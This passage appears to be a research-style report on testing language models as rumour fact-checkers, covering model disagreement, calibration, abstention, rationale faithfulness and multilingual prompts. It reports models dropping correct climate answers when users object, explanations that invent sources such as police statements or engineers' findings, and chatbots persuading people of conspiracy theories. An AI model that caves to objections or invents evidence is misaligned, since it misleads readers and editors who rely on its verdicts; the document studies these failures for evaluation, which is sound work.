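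A user can also change a model's verdict by disputing it. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model tested abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users objected. A test of wording should therefore include a follow-up such as "I don't think that's right", sent after both correct and incorrect verdicts. If the model reverses correct verdicts as often as incorrect ones, it is responding to the user's objection rather than to the evidence.

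### When models disagree with each other

Two models can be equally accurate and still give different answers. Yang and Wang found in 2026 that leading models of comparable accuracy disagreed on 16–38% of the questions in two reasoning benchmarks, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. *Beyond Benchmarks*, which reports a similar test on real claims, is a study by Lenz, whose fact-checking platform gives it a commercial interest in the finding that one chatbot isn't enough.

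Lenz tested five models on claims that its users had submitted since May 2026: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. All five could search the web. They labelled each claim "true", "mostly true", "mixed", "mostly false" or "false", with no option to abstain, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

| Verdicts from the five models | Claims | Share |
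|---|---|---|
| All the same | 365 | 37% |
| One differed from the rest | 246 | 25% |
| Two differed from the other three | 274 | 27% |
| No label had a majority | 112 | 11% |

The company's headline figure is the 63% of claims on which the models failed to agree. In 400 of these 632 cases, the verdicts differed by only one step, such as "true" against "mostly true". On 34 claims, one model answered "true" and another "false".

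The study has no correct labels to check against, so it can't measure accuracy, but disagreements between the models set an upper limit on it. If each claim has one right label, at least one verdict is wrong when a single model dissents, at least two when two dissent, and at least three when there is no majority. At least 1,130 of the 4,985 verdicts are therefore wrong, so the models' average accuracy on this five-step scale can't be higher than 77%.

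The models' confidence ratings gave little warning of disagreement, since they rated 76% of their answers 9 or 10. The models agreed far more often on claims where all five were confident, so confidence across the whole panel carried some information that one model's rating did not.

Some of the disagreement may not come from the models' judgement. Each model answered each claim only once, so the disagreement includes random variation between runs. Each model also did its own searching and may have read different pages. Fable 5 returned no usable answer on 145 claims, so Lenz substituted an older model, Opus 4.8, for those. Giving every model the same saved documents and running each one twice would separate these causes.

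Agreement between models is also easy to overrate. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of how people check articles that rely on data, ten of the 22 participants treated agreement between several tools as a sign that an answer was right. But tools trained on much of the same text, or that found the same web page, can share an error.

### The same questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in autumn 2026, is the first report from the charity's benchmark of AI chatbots. For ten weeks, its fact-checkers and data scientists asked several leading models the same questions every day. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Consistency meant giving materially the same answer over time and however the question was phrased. For this report, the team annotated by hand the repeated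 answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support.

A model's answer can be wrong one day and right the next, but Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases. In one of them, a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehood behind the more sensitive questions.

Other faults were more common. Some chatbots presented old information as current, or gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot that quoted the same outdated rules every day for ten weeks would get a perfect consistency score, so consistency has to be read alongside accuracy.

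These questions mostly have settled answers, so responses to them are probably more stable than responses to questions about a breaking rumour. The daily design also doesn't show why an answer changed from one day to the next. The cause might be an updated model, a new search result or ordinary variation between runs. Asking each question several times on both days would help to rule out ordinary variation.

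### Using confidence to decide when to search

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. A program sorts the verdicts into groups by confidence and takes the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

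Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. If a model is right on 70 of 100 verdicts given with 90% confidence and on 60 of 100 given with 60% confidence, the error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 percentage points.

In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) propose PCC, a method that uses two signals, probabilistic certainty and consistency, instead of the model's own statement of confidence.

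The first is certainty. Before a model writes "true" or "false", it assigns a probability to each possible next word. Certainty is the gap between the total probability of the words that mean "true" and the total for those that mean "false". But if the two most likely words mean the same verdict, the method sets certainty to its maximum of 1, which can overstate it. For example, if "True" has a probability of 0.30, "true" 0.25, "False" 0.24 and "false" 0.21, the gap is only 0.10, but the method sets certainty to 1.

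The second signal is consistency of reasoning. The model explains the claim once on the assumption that it is true and once on the assumption that it is false, and another model scores how strongly the two explanations contradict each other. A model that has learned that Australia's capital is Canberra will still say so when told to assume that it is Sydney, so both explanations agree. For the bridge, a model with no information might write under one assumption that cracks made it unsafe and under the other that inspectors found no damage. These explanations conflict, so consistency is low.

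The two signals together determine what the program does next.

| | Consistent explanations | Conflicting explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Answer from memory | Search for the points in conflict |
| Uncertain | Ask the model what is missing, then search for it | Search in several rounds, reviewing the evidence after each |

PCC was better calibrated than stated confidence on all three fact-checking datasets tested. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, calibration error on scientific claims fell from 23.5 to 12.9. With GPT-4o mini, it fell from 39.4 to 20.8 on HoVER, whose claims require combining several facts.

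PCC also improved verdicts compared with FIRE, an earlier method that uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether to search. On HoVER with GPT-4o, PCC raised F1 from 0.66 to 0.76 for false claims and from 0.39 to 0.52 for true claims. Most other gains were smaller, and a few scores fell, such as Mistral 7B's F1 for false scientific claims, which dropped from 0.57 to 0.53. PCC still did better when both methods used the same search module, so its signals probably account for some of the gain.

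The advice on how to search is less well supported. The paper's text recommends broad searches when the model is uncertain but consistent, although its table shows that targeted searches did better in that case on two of the three datasets.

Other researchers have found stated confidence more useful, at least for some tasks. Duesterwald, Arora and Cardie (2025), in *CornellNLP at CheckThat! 2025*, used GPT-4's ratings to filter verdicts on numerical claims. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's confidence didn't always match its accuracy on medical claims, but its more confident verdicts were more likely to be right.

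Harder questions can remove that advantage. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) asked five recent Chinese models medical questions and measured the chance that a right answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On specialist questions, the results ranged from 0.41 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.61 for Qwen3.7-Plus. Three of the models did much better on easier questions, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 were close to 0.5 even on those. The results on easier questions are imprecise, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only about eight of 200 questions wrong on one dataset.

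For breaking rumours, the riskiest cell in the PCC table is the one where the model answers without searching. Because small earthquakes rarely damage bridges, a model could conclude consistently and with high certainty that the Northgate bridge is open, and never look for the council's page. PCC's datasets test established facts, for which the model's memory can be enough. A newsroom could keep the method for such facts and add a rule that any claim about the past few days triggers a search, however confident the model is.

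### Why permission to abstain affects models differently

A prompt can also let the model answer "cannot tell", but models differ widely in how often they do so. With the fact-checker prompt, which allowed the answer "Other", Qazi and colleagues found that GPT-4 abstained on 65% of claims and Mistral 7B on only 2%. The important measure is how often a model guesses on claims it can't judge correctly. The table compares two invented models, each given 40 such claims.

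| Invented model | Guessing rate | Wrong guesses | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 24 | 16 |
| Model B | 5% | 2 | 38 |

When both models are allowed to abstain, model A still gives many wrong verdicts and model B gives few. Model A might need a stricter rule, such as giving a verdict only if it can quote a source that confirms or denies the claim. Model B might need to be checked for abstaining on claims it could have judged, as the models in Ling and colleagues' tests sometimes did, because a low guessing rate doesn't rule this out.

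Their method can show which problem a model has when applied to posts with known outcomes. It involves removing the "cannot tell" option and checking the model's verdicts on the posts where it had abstained. If about half of these forced verdicts are right on a balanced set, the model had good reason to abstain. If 80% are right, the prompt is making it too cautious.

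## Checking whether the written reasons support the verdict

A model can reach a correct, stable verdict and still give a false reason for it. Suppose the prompt includes the council's traffic page, which lists all bridges as open and inspections as ongoing. Asked whether the Northgate bridge is shut, the model answers that the claim is false and writes, "Council engineers examined the pillars this afternoon and found no cracks." The bridge is open, so the verdict is right and counts as fully correct in an accuracy score. But the model invented the engineers' finding. If an editor prints it and the inspectors report a crack the next morning, the newsroom will have spread false information.

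### Plausible, grounded and faithful reasons

The sentence about the engineers is plausible, because a reader would probably believe it. It isn't grounded, because nothing in the post, the evidence or the public record supports it. Whether it is faithful depends on what produced the verdict. If the model first made up the inspection and then relied on it to answer "false", the rationale is faithful even though it is untrue.

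Conversely, a rationale can be grounded but not faithful. A model might correctly cite the traffic page, but have answered "false" only because it gives that answer to most reports of damage. Grounded reasons can also be untrue, since someone may have forged the evidence, as in Wan and colleagues' experiment.

An editor who publishes the reasons mainly needs them to be grounded, while faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict how the model will judge the next post. If the traffic page decided the verdict, changing the page should change the model's answer.

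Researchers don't always use "faithfulness" in the same way. The scoring prompt in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (2024) defines it as factual agreement between the explanation and the evidence, which this report calls groundedness. A high score under that definition doesn't show that the evidence influenced the verdict.

### CANDY: Chinese claims and faulty explanations

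*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined both verdicts and reasons on a large scale. The researchers collected 20,435 Chinese claims dated from March 2017 to October 2024, mostly from official sites that debunk rumours and from state media. Of these, 9,938 were false, which is what "rumour" means in this dataset, and 10,497 were true. Each claim came with a short summary of the evidence. The researchers created some of the claims by altering a detail or adding a negation.

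The study tested sixteen standard models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, and three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. All nineteen date from early 2025 or before. The models had no web search and had to answer "rumour" or "non-rumour". The few-shot prompts contained one example of each label, and the chain-of-thought prompts asked for five factual statements before the verdict. The table gives percentage accuracy on claims from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. The averages cover the sixteen standard models and come from the study's published scores.

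| Prompt | Average, before | Average, after | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no examples | 74.4 | 68.1 | 85.3 | 74.3 |
| Chain of thought, no examples | 75.8 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 76.8 |
| Plain, two examples | 75.1 | 69.4 | 85.7 | 74.9 |
| Chain of thought, two examples | 78.2 | 71.7 | 87.1 | 78.6 |

Examples and reasoning together raised average accuracy on the newer claims by 3.6 points, less than the gap between old and new claims. Memory probably explains part of that gap, but the two sets of claims may not be equally hard. The reasoning models had no advantage. With examples and chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.6% on newer claims, and the standard DeepSeek-V3 scored 76.1%.

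Chain of thought also tended to make the models' confidence less reliable. When the prompt had no examples, it increased calibration error for 12 of the 16 standard models. For GLM4-9B, the error doubled from 11.8 to 24.3, even though accuracy rose.

Guo and colleagues report that small models called most claims misinformation, but the paper's scores by subject suggest the opposite for at least one of them. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy and F1 on cultural claims are consistent with each other only if it called about 50 of the 1,569 claims false, when 323 actually were. That would mean it accepted far too many false claims, and the explanations show the same tendency.

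The researchers had eleven of the models each explain 2,000 verdicts. Annotators compared the 22,000 explanations with the evidence summaries and found faults in 4,891, which they sorted into seven types.

| Fault | What is wrong with the explanation | Number | Share | With a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | It contains invented facts or reports | 1,703 | 34.8% | 132 |
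| Factual inconsistency | It misstates real facts | 1,340 | 27.4% | 71 |
| Overgeneralised reasoning | It rests on broad or superficial grounds | 716 | 14.6% | 58 |
| Under-informativeness | It is too cautious to be useful | 451 | 9.2% | 27 |
| Context inconsistency | It misreads the claim | 362 | 7.4% | 68 |
| Logical inconsistency | It contradicts itself | 314 | 6.4% | 72 |
| Instruction inconsistency | It ignores the task | 5 | 0.1% | 0 |

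One false claim described a major accident on the Huo County section of the Jingkun Expressway. A model answered "non-rumour" and said that Chinese media had reported the accident, but there were no such reports. Another model confirmed an invented story about a butcher in Jilin who had killed 12 people, and attributed details to the police and the local government. A reader who doesn't look for these sources has no reason to doubt them.

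The other faults are easier to spot. In one case of logical inconsistency, a model accepted the claim that the panda Ya Ya had spent 15 years in the United States, even though it gave the dates of the stay as 2003 to 2023.

Of the 4,891 faulty explanations, 91.2% accompanied a wrong verdict. The paper's text reverses this, stating that 91.2% of wrong verdicts had faulty explanations, which the counts don't show. The other 428 faulty explanations came with correct verdicts, like the invented one about the engineers. If the models were right about 76% of the time, as in the test by subject, only about one correct verdict in 40 had a faulty explanation. The true share could be higher because the evidence summaries averaged 64 tokens and the faulty explanations 208, so an explanation could include invented details that the summary didn't cover.

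The prompt probably encouraged some of the fabrication. It required five factual statements about each claim, even if the model had no information about the event, and it didn't allow "cannot tell" as an answer. The wording of the claim also mattered. Guo and colleagues rewrote 200 claims for which GPT-4o had invented facts. When the rewritten claim denied the event, 93% of the explanations still contained fabrication, and 57% switched to supporting the new version. When the claim was rewritten as a question, only 14% contained fabrication.

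Some improvement was likely on a second attempt because the researchers had picked claims that went wrong the first time. But the 93% for denials suggests that repetition alone explains little of the improvement. For the bridge post, it may therefore be safer to ask "Is the Northgate bridge shut?" than to state that it is shut and ask for a label.

### Testing what determined the verdict

Annotators can check whether reasons are grounded by reading them, but testing faithfulness requires an experiment. Three changes to the prompt are useful:

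- **Remove the cited evidence.** Without the council's page, only the news story about residents' reports remains. A model that relied on the page should change its verdict from "false" to "unverified".
- **Alter the evidence.** If the page now lists the Northgate bridge as closed, the verdict should become "true". A model that still answers "false" probably wasn't relying on the page.
- **Hide the rationale.** The researcher asks for the verdict alone, or cuts the reasoning off partway and asks for an answer. If the verdict is always the same, the missing text may have had little influence on it.

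All three checks can mislead. Another document may support the same verdict. A model may reasonably distrust an altered page that conflicts with the rest of the evidence, and when it can't write out its reasons, it may reach the same answer in a different way. An early verdict also doesn't prove that later reasoning has no effect. Devasier found that LLaDA-8B settled on a verdict within its first few steps, yet its final answer still depended on the reasons it filled in afterwards.

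*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can directly observe whether an explanation is faithful, so no test of faithfulness can be checked against the truth. The thesis adds that current measures capture different notions of faithfulness, so a good score on one may not carry over to another. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can examine those as well as the text. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), a detector that tracked how information changed inside Llama and Qwen models generally identified unfaithful reasoning better than other methods, including early answering and having another model judge the text. Users of commercial models usually can't see those activations, so they have to rely on changes to the prompt.

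### Taking away the cited facts

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, developed the removal test into a method called Fact-Ablated Evaluation. A model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information", and lists the sentences it relied on. A program deletes those sentences and repeats the question, for four rounds in all. Once the evidence is gone, the model should answer "not enough information".

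In one case, Llama 3 8B judged the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London to be supported, citing sentence 1. When that sentence was removed, the model kept its verdict and cited sentence 7, which didn't support the claim.

The main measure, immediate sensitivity, is the proportion of the original accuracy that disappears after the first deletion:

IS = 1 − a₁ / a₀

Here a₀ is accuracy with all the sentences and a₁ is accuracy after one deletion. Both are scored against the original labels, so low accuracy is the goal after a deletion. A second measure is the same comparison after the fourth deletion. The table shows both measures converted back into percentage accuracy on FEVER, a dataset of claims based on Wikipedia.

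| Model | All sentences | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87 | 39 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81 | 20 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83 | 27 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 47 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96 | 86 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with REAL | 96 | 1 | 0 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that untrained models rely more on memory than on the evidence. That fits GPT-4o mini and Llama better than the other two untrained models, which had dropped nearly all their verdicts by the fourth round. The first deletion is also a weak test of memory, because it removes only the sentences the model cited. The four untrained models had listed 65% to 70% of the sentences that annotators marked as evidence, and the annotators' lists were themselves incomplete, so relevant text often remained. On scientific and COVID-19 claims, all four untrained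 models had lost at least 92% of their original accuracy by the end.

REAL is the researchers' training method. It shows the model each claim twice, once with the full text and the correct verdict, and once without the evidence and with "not enough information" as the answer. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

−log P(correct verdict and evidence | claim, full text) − log P("not enough information", no evidence | claim, text without the evidence)

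Three other models first vote on which additional sentences support or refute the claim, so that the second version doesn't leave usable evidence behind.

The method worked well on new subjects. After training only on FEVER, Llama's immediate sensitivity was between 92% and 96% on the three other datasets. The method's large lead over ordinary fine-tuning is less informative. The researchers had excluded claims labelled "not enough information", so the ordinary version was apparently never trained to give that answer. Greater caution could also reduce accuracy. On climate claims, REAL was right on 74.9%, ten points below ordinary fine-tuning, but every claim in that test had a definite verdict, so abstaining could only lower the score.

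A newsroom can run one round of this test without training a model. The test would be most useful for old rumours, where the model can recall the verdict and may not have used the source it cites. Even if the recalled verdict is correct, the citation misleads a reader who takes it as the basis for that verdict.

### Necessary and sufficient reasons

Deleting a document tests the evidence. Deleting one step of the reasoning tests that step. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, measured a step's contribution as the change in the log-probability of the verdict when they removed it:

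Δ = log P(verdict | claim, full rationale) − log P(verdict | claim, rationale without the step)

Suppose a model gives "fake" a probability of 0.90 after reading a full rationale. If the probability falls to 0.60 without the step about the missing source, that step contributes log(0.90/0.60), or 0.41. If removing a remark about capital letters raises the probability to 0.91, the remark contributes −0.01 and the rationale is better without it. A rationale counts as unnecessary if many of its steps are useless by this measure, and as insufficient if too few are useful. To measure sufficiency, the researchers counted how many of the best steps were needed to match the full rationale.

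In rationales that led to correct verdicts, about 43% of the steps had a negative contribution, and most of the others contributed almost nothing. Four or fewer steps were sufficient in only 12.9% of the rationales. That figure may be too low, because the published formula requires the selected steps to make the model slightly more confident than the full rationale does, rather than nearly as confident.

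Reasoning models wrote more steps and called more claims fake. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "over-verification", in which a model that checks more details is more likely to find one that looks wrong and reject the whole claim. For gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, nearly half the rationales consisted entirely of steps with negative contributions.

Their training method, LonsRex, uses these measures to choose examples. Three Qwen3 models wrote rationales for 316,000 fact-checked claims. A program discarded those with wrong verdicts or garbled text and scored the rest in two ways. One score favours rationales in which most steps contribute and the three best steps can't replace the whole. The other is meant to favour kinds of check, such as looking at the source, that recur across the three models' rationales and affect the verdict. The researchers then fine-tuned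 three small models on the 200,000 highest-scoring examples.

The abstract reports an accuracy gain of about 22.97% over the original models. This figure matches the average percentage-point gain over chain-of-thought prompting on a score that combines accuracy with F1. A comparison of training data for the 4-billion-parameter model suggests that most of the gain probably comes from fine-tuning in general. Accuracy is the average over four test sets.

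| Training data | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without rationales | 316,000 | 58.3% |
| All rationales with correct verdicts | 598,000 | 75.8% |
| Correct rationales from Qwen3-32B alone | 202,000 | 78.8% |
| LonsRex's selection | 200,000 | 83.1% |

Choosing rationales by their steps rather than by verdict alone added four to seven points. The small model also beat the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which averaged 80.6% without this training.

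None of this shows that the selected reasons are true. The invented media reports about the expressway accident could have had a large Δ, because a false statement can strongly affect a verdict. The contributions also appear to describe the small model being trained, not the models that wrote the rationales, so they don't show that the rationales were faithful to those models' verdicts. The researchers had the new rationales rated by a language model that had written some of the training data, and it rated them about as highly as Qwen3-32B's. The researchers report no human check.

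### What explanations do to readers

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of how a convincing explanation affects people. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups given different kinds of help, each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations from Wikipedia passages and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows the participants' accuracy in per cent, split by whether GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation of the claim was right.

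| What participants saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73 | 56 |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse with it than with no help. This didn't show in overall accuracy, which was 74% with explanations and 73% with passages. People took one minute per claim with explanations instead of two and a half. Showing arguments for both sides reduced the harm from wrong explanations but also removed much of the benefit of right ones. Participants who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because they noticed it contradicted itself, which doesn't help when a made-up explanation is consistent.

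Later experiments have found similar problems. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document quickly when they had a model's explanations, but they trusted the explanations too much and became less accurate. Retrieved passages also saved time compared with the full document, but did not make people less accurate.

Easy access to evidence may help people avoid accepting wrong verdicts. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people a verdict on each of eight claims, with two evidence documents they could open on the same screen. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third neither. Participants could accept the verdict or choose to do more research. They accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the kind of explanation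 made no significant difference. However, participants who received either explanation read less of the evidence. In those two groups, 55% and 57% opened every document, compared with 83% of those without an explanation.

Explanations can be more useful when readers have everything they need to check them, as they do with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered 72.5% of LSAT questions correctly when they saw a model's explanations and 48.5% when they saw only its answers. Even with the explanations, they recovered from fewer than half of the model's errors. A post about a closed bridge usually doesn't contain the information needed to check whether it is true.

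Guo and colleagues also tested models as assistants, with 48 people whose education ranged from primary school to a master's course. Participants judged 140 claims unaided, with the search engine Baidu, with GPT-4o, or with GPT-4o and web search. These are their percentage accuracies on the 70 claims from after GPT-4o's cutoff. GPT-4o alone scored 71%.

| Education | Alone | Baidu | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with search |
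|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school | 61.7 | 72.3 | 74.3 | 76.7 |
| Middle school | 66.3 | 76.0 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| Undergraduate | 72.3 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 85.0 |
| Master's | 72.7 | 82.0 | 82.7 | 86.7 |

Every group did better with GPT-4o than alone, and best when GPT-4o could search. The paper states that GPT-4o consistently helped more than Baidu, but Baidu was ahead in two of the eight comparisons, counting those on older claims. Each cell of the table covers only three people, so a one-point difference is about two answers. The study also doesn't show how often people followed GPT-4o when it was wrong, which is the mistake Si's participants made.

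*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) measured the effect of wrong verdicts with a newer model and live conversation. Its 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again. The chatbot used GPT-5.1 with web search and came in two versions, one with left-leaning sources and instructions and one with right-leaning ones. Participants used both versions in the first study and chose one in the second. Both versions gave a verdict, reasons and links, and were right on 80% to 91% of headlines. The table shows the average change in trust, with the first study's result before the second's.

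| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

When the chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as a correct verdict raised it. A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust too, so readers may take a lack of confirmation as a hint that a claim is false. The chatbot's politics had little effect. The clearest effect was that correct verdicts on true headlines raised trust less when both the headline and the chatbot were politically distant from the participant.

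The experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the verdict, because every answer contained both. It also had no control group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot. The lack of one is unlikely to explain the main result, since trust in similar headlines moved in opposite directions depending on the verdict.

Models can persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. A newsroom that publishes a model's reasons therefore needs to check them beforehand and correct any errors visibly.

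### A checklist for auditing rationales by hand

1. **Draw a random sample.** Include correct and incorrect verdicts, and keep the exact prompt and evidence for each. If 10 of 100 rationales are faulty, the true rate probably lies between about 5% and 18%.
2. **Use two readers.** Have them work separately and hide whether the verdict was correct, because a right answer makes its reasons look better. Report how often the readers agree.
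3. **Split each rationale into single statements.** "The council's page lists the bridge as open, and engineers found no cracks" contains two, and only one is grounded.
4. **Mark every statement** as supported, contradicted or not found. Check it against the post, the supplied evidence and, for outside facts, a reliable source. Don't count "not found" as supported because it sounds likely.
5. **Open every cited source.** Confirm that it exists, that it contains the stated fact, and that its date fits the claim. If a rationale mentions "media reports" without naming any, mark them as not found until someone locates one.
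6. **Compare the rationale with the claim.** Look for missed negations, changed numbers and parts of the claim that the model didn't address.
7. **Check that the verdict follows.** A missing source can support "unverified", but not "false". Flag any verdict that rests mainly on tone or detail, as some of LeRuD's did.
8. **Test the reasons that seem decisive.** Rerun the prompt without the cited document, then with its key fact reversed, and then with no rationale. Run the unchanged prompt several times as well, to see how much the verdict varies by itself.
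9. **Count the faults separately for correct and incorrect verdicts.** Report invented sources on their own line, since readers are least likely to notice them.

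## Judging rumours in different languages

Suppose the bridge post is in Turkish: "Northgate köprüsü kapanmış, ayaklarından birinde çatlak varmış." The ending *-mış* usually shows that the writer heard about the closure or inferred it, and didn't see it happen. A translation program might return "The Northgate bridge has closed and one of its pillars is cracked", which could be an eyewitness report. In the worked prompt, "hearing that" is a sign of second-hand information, but this translation has no such sign. A model that reads the Turkish still has the clue, but it may understand Turkish less well than English.

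Anyone who adapts the prompt for Turkish posts has to choose a language for each part of it.

| Part | Risk of using English | Risk of using Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The model may answer in the wrong language | The model may follow them less reliably |
| Examples | They can't show how Turkish marks hearsay | Labelled Turkish posts may be scarce |
| Reasoning | The model may mistranslate the post along the way | The model may reason less well |
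| The post itself | Translation can lose hearsay, jokes and names | The model may misread it |

Researchers have rarely varied these one at a time, and the evidence is much better for some choices than for others.

### The language of the instructions

Chen and colleagues tested this on rumours. They gave four models Chinese posts and news items from the COVID-19 pandemic, with instructions in English and then in Chinese. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

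| Model | English instructions | Chinese instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 65.1 |
| GLM-6B | 80.6 | 78.2 |
| GLM-130B | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.3 | 46.9 |

English instructions matched or beat Chinese ones for every model. GPT-3.5's scores are consistent with a test set of 458 items, a quarter of the dataset, in which case switching between English and Chinese instructions would make a difference of 18 verdicts. The choice of model mattered more than the language of the instructions. With English instructions, GLM-6B, a model trained on both Chinese and English, beat GPT-3.5 by more than 11 points.

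These models date from 2023. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2025) tested six newer open models in 20 languages, but on a different task. The models had to decide whether a social media post matched an existing fact-check, which doesn't require judging whether the claim is true. GPT-4.1 translated the instructions into each language, and native or proficient speakers checked the translations.

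The next table covers pairs in which the post and the fact-check were in the same language. It gives the average macro-F1 with English instructions and, in brackets, the change when the instructions were in the post's language.

| Model | Task description | With ten examples | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 77.8 (−1.5) | 70.7 (+0.8) | 83.1 (−6.3) |
| Qwen3 14B | 77.1 (+3.2) | 74.7 (+0.4) | 85.2 (−4.8) |
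| Gemma 3 12B | 58.7 (+6.4) | 70.1 (+0.3) | 58.9 (+2.0) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.5 (+10.9) | 72.7 (+0.8) | 52.4 (+5.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1 (−7.2) | 51.1 (+4.4) | 67.2 (−2.3) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4 (+0.5) | 54.0 (+0.7) | 75.5 (−2.0) |

With ten examples in the prompt, changing the language of the instructions shifted scores by less than a point for five of the six models. The language mattered most when the prompt contained little information. When the prompt was only a question, with no description of the task, Qwen3 14B scored 9.2 points lower if the question was in the post's language.

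The Gemma models did better with instructions in the local language, partly because their English scores were so low. Gemma 3 27B had a macro-F1 of only 52.4 with an English chain of thought. A program that always answered "no match" would score about 46, because only 16% of the pairs in the dataset were real matches. The highest score in the table, 85.2, came from Qwen3 14B with English instructions and a chain of thought. English is therefore a reasonable first choice, but which language works better depends on the model.

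### Examples and reasoning

Examples in the post's language could show the model how that language marks hearsay, as well as what the labels mean. Few studies have tested whether they work better than English examples. Some evidence suggests that examples help in languages models handle badly. In *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset in ten African languages and English, few-shot prompting improved the results of one model, AfriqueQwen-14B, by up to 43%.

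The Qwen3 models in the last table scored 5 to 6 points lower when the chain-of-thought prompt was in the post's language. That prompt may also have changed the language they reasoned in, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reasoning language.

Singhal, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Fact-Checking using LLMs*, tested English reasoning on claims in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Tamil. The models they used are now several generations old. For each language, the researchers used 250 true and 250 false claims from 2021 or earlier, and gave the models no evidence. The plain prompt asked for an answer in English, and the chain-of-thought prompt added "Let's reason step-by-step in English".

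Singhal and colleagues counted inconclusive answers as wrong, so the table also gives accuracy on definite answers alone, calculated from their counts. All figures are averages over the five languages.

| Model | Plain: accuracy | Inconclusive, of 500 | Accuracy when definite | English reasoning: accuracy | Inconclusive, of 500 | Accuracy when definite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 74 | 59% | 41% | 146 | 57% |
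| GPT-4o | 55% | 47 | 60% | 57% | 30 | 61% |
| Llama 3 70B | 54% | 48 | 59% | 47% | 93 | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 60 | 56% | 42% | 101 | 52% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 47% | 114 | 61% | 50% | 67 | 58% |

Reasoning in English appears to have lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by nine points and raised GPT-4o's by two. Most of GPT-3.5's loss came from extra inconclusive answers, and its definite answers were almost as accurate as before. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy rose by three points because it gave definite answers more often, even though those answers became less accurate. The reasoning prompt therefore mainly changed how often each model gave a definite answer.

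The researchers also tried a two-stage method called cross-lingual prompting, in which the model first works through the statement and a second prompt uses that output to get the verdict. GPT-4o reached its best average, 59%, with this method, but GPT-3.5 scored only 44%. None of these prompts asked for reasoning in the claim's own language, so the study doesn't show whether English was the better choice.

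### Why the Tamil score is misleading

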